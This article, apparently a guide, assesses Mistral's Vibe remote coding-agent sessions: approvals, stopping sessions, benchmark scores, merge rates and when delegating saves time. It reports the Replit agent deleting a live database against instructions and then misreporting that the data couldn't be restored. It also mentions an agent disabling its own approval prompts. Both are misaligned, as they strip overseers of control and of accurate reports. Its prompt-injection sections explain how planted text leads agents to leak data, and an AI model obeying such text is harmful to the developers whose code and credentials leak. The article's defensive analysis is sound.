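### Notifications and questions

Without notifications, the developer has to keep checking whether the agent has finished. In its May post, Mistral promised a notification when a scheduled task ends, but this was for Work mode, the part of Vibe for office tasks.

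GitHub can notify the developer about only some of what happens in a session. The agent opens the pull request in her name, and GitHub doesn't normally notify people about their own activity. She may get an email if the CI run fails, but not if it passes. If the agent stops to ask a question before it has pushed any code, there is no activity on GitHub to trigger a notification.

The agent has been able to ask the developer questions since the launch, and this form of supervision suits remote sessions best. The agent pauses, the developer answers from any browser, and the work continues. In the terminal, the agent can ask several questions at once, each with two to four suggested answers and the option to write a different one, according to the Vibe CLI's README from June. Remote sessions may use the same format, but Mistral doesn't document it.

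An unanswered question can end the session, because the agent waits only three hours for a reply. Until Mistral confirms that notifications work, it makes sense for the developer to stay for the first few minutes, when the agent reads the code and is most likely to find the request unclear. After that, she can set a reminder to check the session again before the three hours are up.

### Approving actions beforehand

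Approvals are much better documented for the terminal than for remote sessions. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes four settings, as of late November:

| Setting | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| `ask` | Nothing that requires a tool |
| `accept-edits` | Edit files |
| `smart-approve` | Anything that a second model judges safe |
| `auto-approve` | Everything, including shell commands |

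In June, the agent needed approval by default for its actions, including edits. By late October, the default let it edit files without approval and required approval only for shell commands and other sensitive actions.

Even this default would be awkward for unattended work. To fix the leap-day bug, the agent has to run the tests with a shell command. If the developer has left, the agent would wait for permission to run it, and the session would time out without a fix. She could allow certain commands in advance, such as the one that runs the tests, but she can't predict every command a long task will need.

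Smart approve is Mistral's attempt to solve this problem. Vibe first applies the user's rules, which always allow some commands and always block others. It then looks for an earlier approval of the same action. If neither check determines whether to run the action, a model judges it based on the user's request and the action's details. Vibe runs the action if the model considers it safe. Otherwise, Vibe sends the reason back to the agent so that it can try something safer, and asks the user only if the agent keeps attempting risky actions or the model can't decide.

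An agent could work this way for quite a while without needing anyone. The judging model may also be harder to mislead than the agent, because Mistral doesn't describe it as reading the files and web pages that the agent has read. But it can miss a dangerous action that looks ordinary. For example, running the tests seems reasonable when the agent is fixing a date bug, even if the test files contain harmful code. By default, Vibe uses a small, fast model for these decisions where one is available, and Mistral acknowledges that a larger one can be more accurate. Mistral also warns that smart approve "is a classifier, not a sandbox", so an action that the model wrongly approves runs with all of the user's access.

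It is uncertain how much of this applies to remote sessions. In May, Mistral said that developers could "manage sensitive actions" in them, but in mid-June it still listed approvals as planned. By 27 November, it described its approval model as consistent across the terminal, VS Code and Vibe Code Web. However, the instructions after that statement cover only terminal keys, and Mistral also warned that a shared engine "does not imply identical features". Approvals have probably reached remote sessions in some form, since the November statement includes Vibe Code Web. A developer can check by asking the agent to run a harmless test and seeing whether it waits for her approval. Asking it to list the files in a folder wouldn't be a reliable check, because Vibe runs some read-only commands without approval by default.

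Despite Mistral's promises, teleport may not carry approvals to the cloud, since the company's November description doesn't mention them. If an approval is lost, the agent just has to ask again, but losing a refusal would be worse. For example, if the developer has just stopped the agent from running a script that rewrites old orders, she should repeat the ban in the remote session.

### Why an instruction isn't an approval

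A developer without approvals might write "don't change the database without asking me" in her prompt, but the agent may not obey. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data.

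The agent had read the instruction but could still delete the data, because no rule outside the model prevented it. Nobody had attacked the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also worked on making restoration easier and on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

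Separating the databases was the most useful of these changes, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions and nobody is watching. Mistral's sandbox offers similar protection as long as the developer keeps live passwords out of it, since the agent then can't log in to the shop's real database and delete it.

Approval rules also need protection from the agent. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot for VS Code that let a misled agent turn off its own approval prompts. Vibe faces a related problem because a repository can contain Vibe settings that include tool permissions. In the terminal, Vibe loads these settings only after the user marks the folder as trusted. Mistral doesn't describe such a step for remote sessions, so a team should review changes to these settings as carefully as it reviews code.

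The README also describes an experimental feature called hooks. A team can write a small program that runs before each of the agent's actions and rejects any that break a rule, such as a ban on deleting whole folders. Hooks would suit unattended work well, but Mistral has documented them only for the terminal.

### Stopping a session

In mid-June, Mistral said that users couldn't cancel, interrupt or manually stop a remote session. If the agent misread the leap-day request and began rewriting the shop's whole calendar, the developer could watch but couldn't end the session.

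Mistral's later descriptions are more encouraging but less specific. It said on 27 October that Vibe Code could be interrupted "at any step", and on 28 November that Vibe "lets you steer or stop at any point". Both statements cover several versions of the product, including the terminal, where interrupting the agent is easy. The best evidence for remote sessions is the Slack guide of 29 November, in which Mistral tells users to open the web session to "steer the agent". At least some customers can therefore probably steer remote sessions. They may also have a stop button, but no dated statement confirms this.

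Steering an agent with messages can't replace a stop button, especially when something has gone badly wrong. A message such as "leave the calendar alone" works only if the agent reads it and complies, while a stop button should work whatever the model does.

A developer who finds no stop button could withdraw the GitHub app's authorisation. That would probably prevent further pushes, but the agent might keep working in the sandbox, with internet access, and using up her monthly allowance until the session reaches its 24-hour limit. It is better to look for the button during a first small session than in an emergency.

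### Prompt injection

The developer's request and everything the agent reads reach the language model as text. Developers expect the model to treat the request as an instruction and the rest as information, but nothing in the model reliably enforces this distinction. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent is likely to read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the developer.

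Such text could be in a repository file, a web page, a command's output, or a comment that the developer pastes into the session. For the leap-day bug, the agent might look up how a date library handles leap years and open a page that someone has tampered with, even though the developer made no mistake.

Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together put an AI agent at risk of leaking data: it can read private information, it is exposed to text from strangers, and it can send information out. A remote session on a company's code normally meets all three, because the sandbox contains a copy of the repository, the agent reads packages and web pages, and the sandbox has outbound internet access by default.

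Removing the agent's access to the code, its exposure to text written by outsiders, or its outbound access would prevent most leaks. The first two are hard to remove, because the agent needs the code to do its job and almost any project includes text written by outsiders. Outbound access is the obvious one to restrict, but as of 1 December Mistral didn't let users do so.

Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a microVM can keep a program away from its host, but without control over outgoing traffic, it can't stop the program from sending out data or using the credentials inside. He was writing for Vercel, which sells sandboxes and benefits if readers agree, but his reasoning still applies to Mistral's design, in which the sandbox contains both the code and a GitHub token.

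An attack is more likely to succeed when the agent works unattended, because nobody is there to interrupt it. In a terminal session with the default setting, the agent would normally have to ask for approval before uploading a file by shell command, and a developer fixing a date bug might wonder why it was trying to contact an unknown address. In a remote session without approvals, the upload could finish within seconds, hours before the developer looked at the activity stream.

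### How often agents fall for it

Such attacks have worked on real coding agents. In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), Liu and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the kind of outside material that developers add to their projects, then checked whether Cursor and GitHub Copilot ran the commands. Their 314 test cases covered 70 known attack techniques, including stealing credentials and sending out data. In the most vulnerable setup, 84% of the attacks succeeded.

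We can't tell from that number how often Vibe would fail. The researchers published the study in September 2025, three months before the first version of Vibe came out, and they tested other companies' agents with the models of the time. Newer models may well resist better. The 84% is also a share of deliberate attacks, and most ordinary sessions will probably never encounter hostile text.

Even a much lower rate would be a problem for private code, because an attacker can put the same text in a widely used package and needs only a few of the many agents that read it to comply. Mistral AI's security advice gives no success rate for attacks on Vibe, so customers can't judge how well its models resist them.

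Neither the Replit incident nor the flaw that Microsoft fixed involved Vibe. The closest case Mistral has disclosed involved Le Chat, the chatbot that later became the Vibe assistant. In September 2024, Mistral added a protection after researchers Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes reported a disguised prompt that could make the chatbot leak personal data. Users had to paste the prompt into the chat themselves, and Mistral said the problem hadn't affected anyone.

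A coding agent needs no such help from its user, because it searches for text on its own. Mistral responded to a report of this kind in the Le Chat case, but that case is too old and too different from remote sessions to be much evidence about them.

### Whether reviewing the pull request is enough

Mistral argued in April that developers could "review the result instead of every keystroke that produced it". For the code, this is a good argument. Developers don't usually watch their colleagues type, and a pull request that changes three files is easier to judge than several hours of commands. If GitHub requires a review and the team's rules leave no way around it, the agent's code can't reach the main branch until another person has approved it.

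But a pull request shows only what the agent changed in the repository. Suppose the developer starts the leap-day session at six in the evening. At 6:20, the agent reads a package with hidden instructions and sends the shop's settings file to an unfamiliar address. It then fixes the date check correctly and opens a pull request at seven. Jonas reviews it carefully the next morning, finds nothing wrong and approves it, unaware that the settings file was leaked.

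Pushing the branch can also have effects before anyone reviews it. The push probably starts the team's CI immediately, and the CI server may have passwords that the sandbox doesn't. Some teams automatically publish a preview of every new branch, so unreviewed code could be running on a public website while the developer is away.

The team can reject bad code in a pull request or revert it after a merge, but it can't undo these events. If a password leaks, the team can only replace it, and it has to know about the leak first.

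The developer should therefore read the activity stream as well as the pull request, particularly after a session on private code. She doesn't need to follow every step, but should look mainly for contact with unfamiliar addresses, unexpected packages and commands unrelated to the task. Jonas can't do this for her if sessions are still private. A team could ask developers to confirm in the pull request that they have checked the stream.

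### Safeguards that work without a person

Mistral AI lists only two protections against prompt injection in remote sessions. Commands and file changes are visible in the activity stream, and GitHub's rules apply to whatever the agent pushes. Mistral also gives users some advice, such as keeping tasks narrow. The table also includes its general precautions for the sandbox.

| Measure | Does it need a person? | What it can prevent |
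|---|---|---|
| Activity stream | Yes, during the session | Little, unless the developer can step in quickly |
| Narrow task | Yes, because it only makes odd behaviour easier to spot | Little by itself |
| Required review on GitHub | Yes, but only before the merge | Bad code reaching the main branch |
| Required tests on GitHub | No | Code that fails the tests reaching the main branch |
| Isolated sandbox | No | Damage to the developer's laptop |
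| Test credentials with few rights | No, once she has set them up | Serious harm from a stolen password |

None of these measures would have stopped the upload at 6:20. Someone watching the activity stream could have seen it, but might have had no way to intervene. A list of approved addresses would probably have blocked it.

Teams that need this protection can build it around the terminal version. The proxy in Docker's setup works the same way whether or not the developer is at her desk.

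Mistral doesn't let customers restrict a remote session's outbound access, so the developer can only limit what the agent could leak. She can leave the agent unattended on a public project if the GitHub token gives no access to private repositories. With private code, limiting the agent's passwords and repositories helps, but it is safer to also stay nearby while the agent installs packages or reads outside material. If a leak of the code would do serious damage, an unattended remote session is the wrong choice until customers can restrict outbound access.

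## Which tasks are routine, and whether delegating them saves time

When Mistral announced its remote agents, it recommended them for work that "takes a developer's time without taking their judgment". Its examples were refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), generating tests, upgrading dependencies, investigating CI failures and fixing bugs. But a task's type is a poor guide to how much judgment it needs. Correcting the leap-day check and finding out why the shop occasionally charges a customer twice are both bug fixes, but the second could take an experienced developer a week.

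### Three tests for a routine task

A task is routine for a remote agent if it passes three tests:

- The developer can state the goal in a few sentences and leave no important decision open.
- She can check the result much faster than she could produce it.
- The repository contains everything the agent needs, apart from public packages and documentation.

The leap-day bug meets all three criteria. The goal fits in a sentence, a short test can check it, and the faulty code is in the repository. If the fix also has to set a renewal date for subscriptions, the task isn't routine until someone at the shop picks the date.

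The third test matches Mistral's advice to use the terminal or VS Code for work that depends on local files or secrets. Mistral also suggests remote sessions for tasks too long for the developer to want to keep her computer on. Its advice doesn't cover how hard the result is to check, which greatly affects how much time she saves.

The shop uses a library to calculate delivery dates, and the publisher has stopped fixing security holes in version 3, so the developer wants to upgrade this dependency to version 4. She can state that goal in one sentence, and the repository contains every line that uses the library. The agent can download the new version, read the publisher's notes on what changed, adapt the code and run the tests.

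Whether she can check the result depends on those tests. If version 4 counts Saturday as a working day and no test places an order on a Friday, the tests will pass and the shop will promise deliveries it can't make. When a project's tests cover little of its behavior, it is safer to have the agent first write tests that record how version 3 behaves. Once she has read them, the upgrade is much closer to routine.

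**A bug that appears only in production** causes double charges only in the week before Mother's Day, and never on the developer's own machine. The goal is easy to state, but the evidence is in the server logs and the payment company's records, which the agent can't see. The agent might find a suspicious line and change it. The tests would pass, but they passed before the change too, so the developer wouldn't know whether the bug was gone until the next busy week.

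She can make part of this job routine by doing the diagnosis herself. For example, if she finds in the logs that the shop repeats a payment request when the first one takes too long, she can ask the agent for a test that sends the same request twice and a fix that charges the customer only once.

The other tasks on Mistral's list also vary in how routine they are. Existing tests can confirm that a refactoring didn't change the shop's behaviour, but not that the new structure is better, so the developer should specify the structure she wants. Generated tests are harder to check than they look, because the agent can keep editing a test until it passes and may record a wrong price as the expected one. A reviewer can put a deliberate mistake in the code and see whether the new tests fail. Fixing a CI failure is routine if the error output points to the code, but less so if the cause is a setting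 or password on the CI server.

### What 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified measures

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Vibe's remote sessions. Mistral's announcement doesn't give the share of sessions that end in a pull request or the share of those pull requests that teams merge. The company may well have such figures from using the system before launch.

The closest available number is Medium 3.5's score on SWE-Bench Verified, where it solved 388 of 500 real problems (77.6%) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. A grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The repair must make the tests that failed because of the bug pass, without breaking any that passed before.

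Most problems in SWE-bench Verified are routine, with a clear description, available code and automatic tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of them as bug fixes and only 4% as refactoring. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about dependency upgrades or test generation. Software engineers estimated that 39% of the problems would take someone who knew the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% would take up to an hour. Nearly half the problems come from the web framework Django.

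A score also depends on the program that runs the model. Brand and Denain mention that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom program. Medium 3.5 could do better or worse in a remote session than in Mistral's benchmark run, for instance because of the 30-second limit on commands.

By the time Mistral published the score, OpenAI, which had created the Verified version, had already stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), from February, describes two faults:

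- **Flawed problems.** Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned. A correct fix with any other function name would fail.
- **Leaked answers.** The problems and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

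Flawed tests lower scores, and leaked answers raise them. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. Medium 3.5 scores close to that, so it may be very good at small bug fixes, have memorized some of the answers, or both. We can't tell which from OpenAI's check for leaked answers, because it was done before Medium 3.5 came out.

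OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation, The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a flawless test suite can't check everything a colleague would object to. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying reviewers. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for problems from SWE-Bench Verified and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which were which.

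The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, it found that maintainers wouldn't merge about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. Some solutions were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different code or didn't fix the bug.

If the same were true of Medium 3.5, maintainers would accept about 194 of its 388 solutions, or 39% of all the problems. This is a rough guess, because METR didn't test Medium 3.5 and the newest model it tested came out in September 2025. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a Vibe user can give the agent comments and have it try again. Still, the 77.6% figure doesn't measure how likely a developer's colleagues are to accept the agent's fix.

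### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

Researchers have also studied pull requests that agents opened in real projects. Most of this work uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Studies usually focus on 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark).

Vibe isn't in the AIDev dataset. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the dataset covers the period up to 1 August 2025, four months before Mistral released Vibe. It includes OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin.

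*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71% of the 33,596 pull requests in its sample. The table shows the share merged for each agent, overall and for the kinds of work that Mistral recommends. Dependency upgrades probably fall mostly under "build".

| Agent | All | Bug fixes | Tests | Refactoring | Build | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
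| Codex | 83% | 82% | 84% | 80% | 87% | 86% |
| Cursor | 65% | 68% | 62% | 65% | 57% | 94% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 57% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 80% |
| Devin | 54% | 43% | 50% | 57% | 58% | 61% |
| Copilot | 43% | 42% | 37% | 48% | 50% | 63% |

Some of these percentages come from very few pull requests. Claude Code had only six for tests, eight for build and five for CI, and Cursor had 16 for CI.

Across all five agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 79% of CI changes and 74% of build changes, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. This supports part of Mistral's list, but the list also includes bug fixes, which were merged less often than average.

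The choice of agent made more difference than the type of task. Projects merged 81% of Codex's new features, about the same share as its refactorings and bug fixes, although a new feature usually takes more judgment. They merged Copilot's tests no more often than its new features. We can't tell from a label such as "test" or "fix" whether the goal was clear or the result easy to check, so we can't use these figures to confirm that tasks that pass the three tests for routine work succeed more often.

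*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that well-structured work, such as changes to CI, had higher merge rates than other work early in a project's life. Later, the merge rates for different tasks became more alike.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counted only pull requests that someone had merged or closed. Projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and 83% of those by people, but people and agents didn't work on the same mix of tasks.

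Future datasets of agent pull requests may miss much of Vibe's work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) says that the AIDev dataset identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels on pull requests and information in commits. Vibe's remote sessions act in the developer's name, so researchers could find them only if the commits or pull requests mention Vibe. *Agent or Human?* (2026) warns that counts based on such markers are a lower bound.

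### Why projects reject agents' work

A closed pull request doesn't necessarily contain bad code. Ehsani and colleagues took a sample of 600 that projects hadn't merged and looked for the main reason:

| Reason | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Nobody meaningfully reviewed it | 38% |
| Another pull request already did the same work | 23% |
| It failed automatic builds or tests | 17% |
| The project didn't want the feature | 4% |
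| The code was wrong or incomplete | 6% |
| Other reasons, or no longer accessible | 12% |

A large share of the pull requests went unreviewed, which may be partly because strangers can send open source projects work that nobody requested. A Vibe user normally requests changes to her own team's code, so she should find a reviewer more easily, though a busy team can ignore pull requests too.

Test failures are more relevant to her. In the same study, each additional failed CI check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. If the shop's full test suite takes too long for the sandbox, the agent may open its pull request without complete test results.

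*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only pull requests with at least one human comment. Of the 353 rejected ones, 36% showed a clear failure by the agent, and 31% were rejected for reasons such as being a duplicate or a test submission. The researchers couldn't establish a reason for the other 33%.

They also examined 364 merged cases and found that in 15% a reviewer had asked for changes or corrected the code personally. These merges count as successes for the agent, even though someone else did part of the work. Another 79% showed no visible sign of revisions. Some of that code was probably good from the start, but reviewers may have approved some of it without reading it closely.

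These visible revisions were much more common with Copilot than with Codex. Only one of the 167 merged Codex cases in the sample had a correction by a reviewer. One possible explanation is that Codex users often checked the result before opening a pull request, so the bad attempts never reached GitHub. If so, Codex's 83% partly reflects when people opened the pull request. Vibe's agent can open a pull request itself at the end of a session, which would leave more bad attempts in the statistics.

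### Review takes time too

Even a successful session produces code that someone has to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a company produces much more code, following 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, and the company didn't limit how much they could spend.

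The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Some of this growth may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers also compared developers with colleagues in the same month. This stricter comparison suggested that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The benefit was clear in newer repositories but small and uncertain in older ones.

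Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company let automatic reviewers take over much of the work:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
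| Pull requests with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that developers later reverted didn't rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and the study had no data on outages or on how hard the code became to maintain. Pull requests labelled as AI work took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same person. That period includes waiting as well as reading, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% more effort.

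A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured remote agents separately. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including users of Codex and Copilot's remote agent. The agents' commits added 85% to a developer's usual number in the first ten weeks but 34% in weeks 21 to 30, probably because many people experimented at first and then settled on fewer uses.

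Gains also varied widely around the average. The least active quarter of developers gained 105%, while the most active quarter, who made about 20 commits a week, gained 7%. A professional who writes code every day can probably expect a gain closer to 7%.

Much of the extra code never became finished software. After developers adopted autocomplete, agents they supervised and remote agents, their commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by 50% and releases of new versions by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. More code helps only a little if nobody has time to review it, combine it with other work and prepare a release.

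Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output initially grows when it receives 1% more input. With unlimited input and no extra human effort, in the model, the stage's output can rise to at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3) times its old level. If θ is 0.5, the limit is about 1.26, so the stage would produce at most 26% more, however much code agents wrote.

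### When delegating a task saves time

A developer can make a similar calculation for a single task. Say it would take her T minutes by hand. She needs s minutes to describe it to the agent and r minutes to review the result, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, she does the whole task herself.

With the agent, she spends s + r minutes in every case, plus T minutes in the share of cases where it fails. On average, that is s + r + (1 − p)T. Without the agent, she would spend T, so she saves:

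**pT − s − r**

If a developer spends 5 minutes describing a task and 15 reviewing the result, and the agent has a 70% chance of success, delegating a one-hour task saves her an average of 0.7 × 60 − 20 = 22 minutes. Delegating a 25-minute task takes her an average of 2.5 minutes longer than doing it by hand, even though the agent usually succeeds.

She breaks even when T equals (s + r)/p, which is just under 29 minutes in this example. The next table shows how long a task has to be before delegating it pays, if the description always takes 5 minutes:

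| Review time | 50% success | 70% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 29 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 70 minutes | 50 minutes | 39 minutes |

The three tests for a routine task correspond to the three quantities that the person delegating it can influence. A clear goal shortens the description, an easily checked result shortens the review, and a complete repository makes success more likely. Review time matters a lot. For a one-hour task, cutting the review from 15 minutes to 9 saves as much time as raising the chance of success from 70% to 80%.

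Small fixes are often not worth delegating. If delegating a task takes 20 minutes of a developer's time, handing off a 15-minute bug fix would lose her 5 minutes, even if the agent never failed. Many problems in SWE-Bench Verified are this small. However, a five-line change may need only a one-line prompt and two or three minutes of review. Delegating even a short task can then save time, but only if she can judge the change that quickly.

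The formula simplifies a few things:

- A failed session may still be useful, for example because the agent found the faulty line. She then needs less than T minutes to finish.
- She can send the agent back instead of giving up. If another round costs her 10 minutes and works half the time, the average saving on a one-hour task rises from 22 minutes to 28.
- She may approve a fix that is wrong. If customers find the mistake a month later, the repair could cost more than the agent ever saved.
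- A colleague's review belongs in r only if it takes longer than it would for her own code, since her handwritten fix would need a review too.

The estimate of 22 minutes saved also leaves out the agent's price. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If a developer costs $60 an hour, that equals 19 minutes of work, which would offset most of the saving. A Vibe subscription may well be far cheaper per task, but Mistral hasn't published how many typical sessions its monthly allowance covers.

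### What parallel sessions change

A remote agent may take 40 minutes to finish a task, but the developer can do something else in the meantime, so the formula counts only her own time. If she runs several sessions at once, she also gets the results sooner than if she ran them one after another.

The saving on each task stays the same however many agents run at once. If she delegates ten one-hour tasks, she spends 200 minutes on descriptions and reviews and, on average, another 180 minutes on the three tasks that fail. The total is 380 minutes instead of 600, which saves her 22 minutes per task. Delegating ten 25-minute tasks loses her 25 minutes in total.

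Her attention also limits how many sessions she can use. Including failures, each one-hour task takes her 38 minutes on average, so in an eight-hour day she could finish 12 or 13 tasks instead of eight. Faster agents or a higher session quota wouldn't increase that number. She would reach it only if switching between a dozen problems took no time, which is unlikely.

Her colleagues also get more work. If Jonas has to approve all her pull requests, he now has about 12 a day to read instead of eight. When several developers delegate as she does, pull requests either wait longer for review or are reviewed less thoroughly, much as they were at the company that doubled its output.

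She could also run three sessions on the same task and keep the best result. If each had an independent 70% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But if she has to read all three results at 15 minutes each, her saving on a one-hour task falls from 22 minutes to about 8. If automatic tests can reliably pick out a good result and she reads only that one, her saving rises to about 38 minutes. In practice, the three attempts aren't independent, because the same model is likely to misinterpret the same prompt in the same way.

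Vibe's success rate, p, is unknown, but a team can estimate it for its own code. For the first 20 sessions, the developer can record how long each task would have taken by hand, how long she spent on the description and review, and whether she could use the result. If 14 sessions succeed, the true rate for similar tasks is probably between 48% and 86%. With a 20-minute overhead, delegating a one-hour task would save time on average anywhere in that range, but delegating a half-hour task could either save or lose time.
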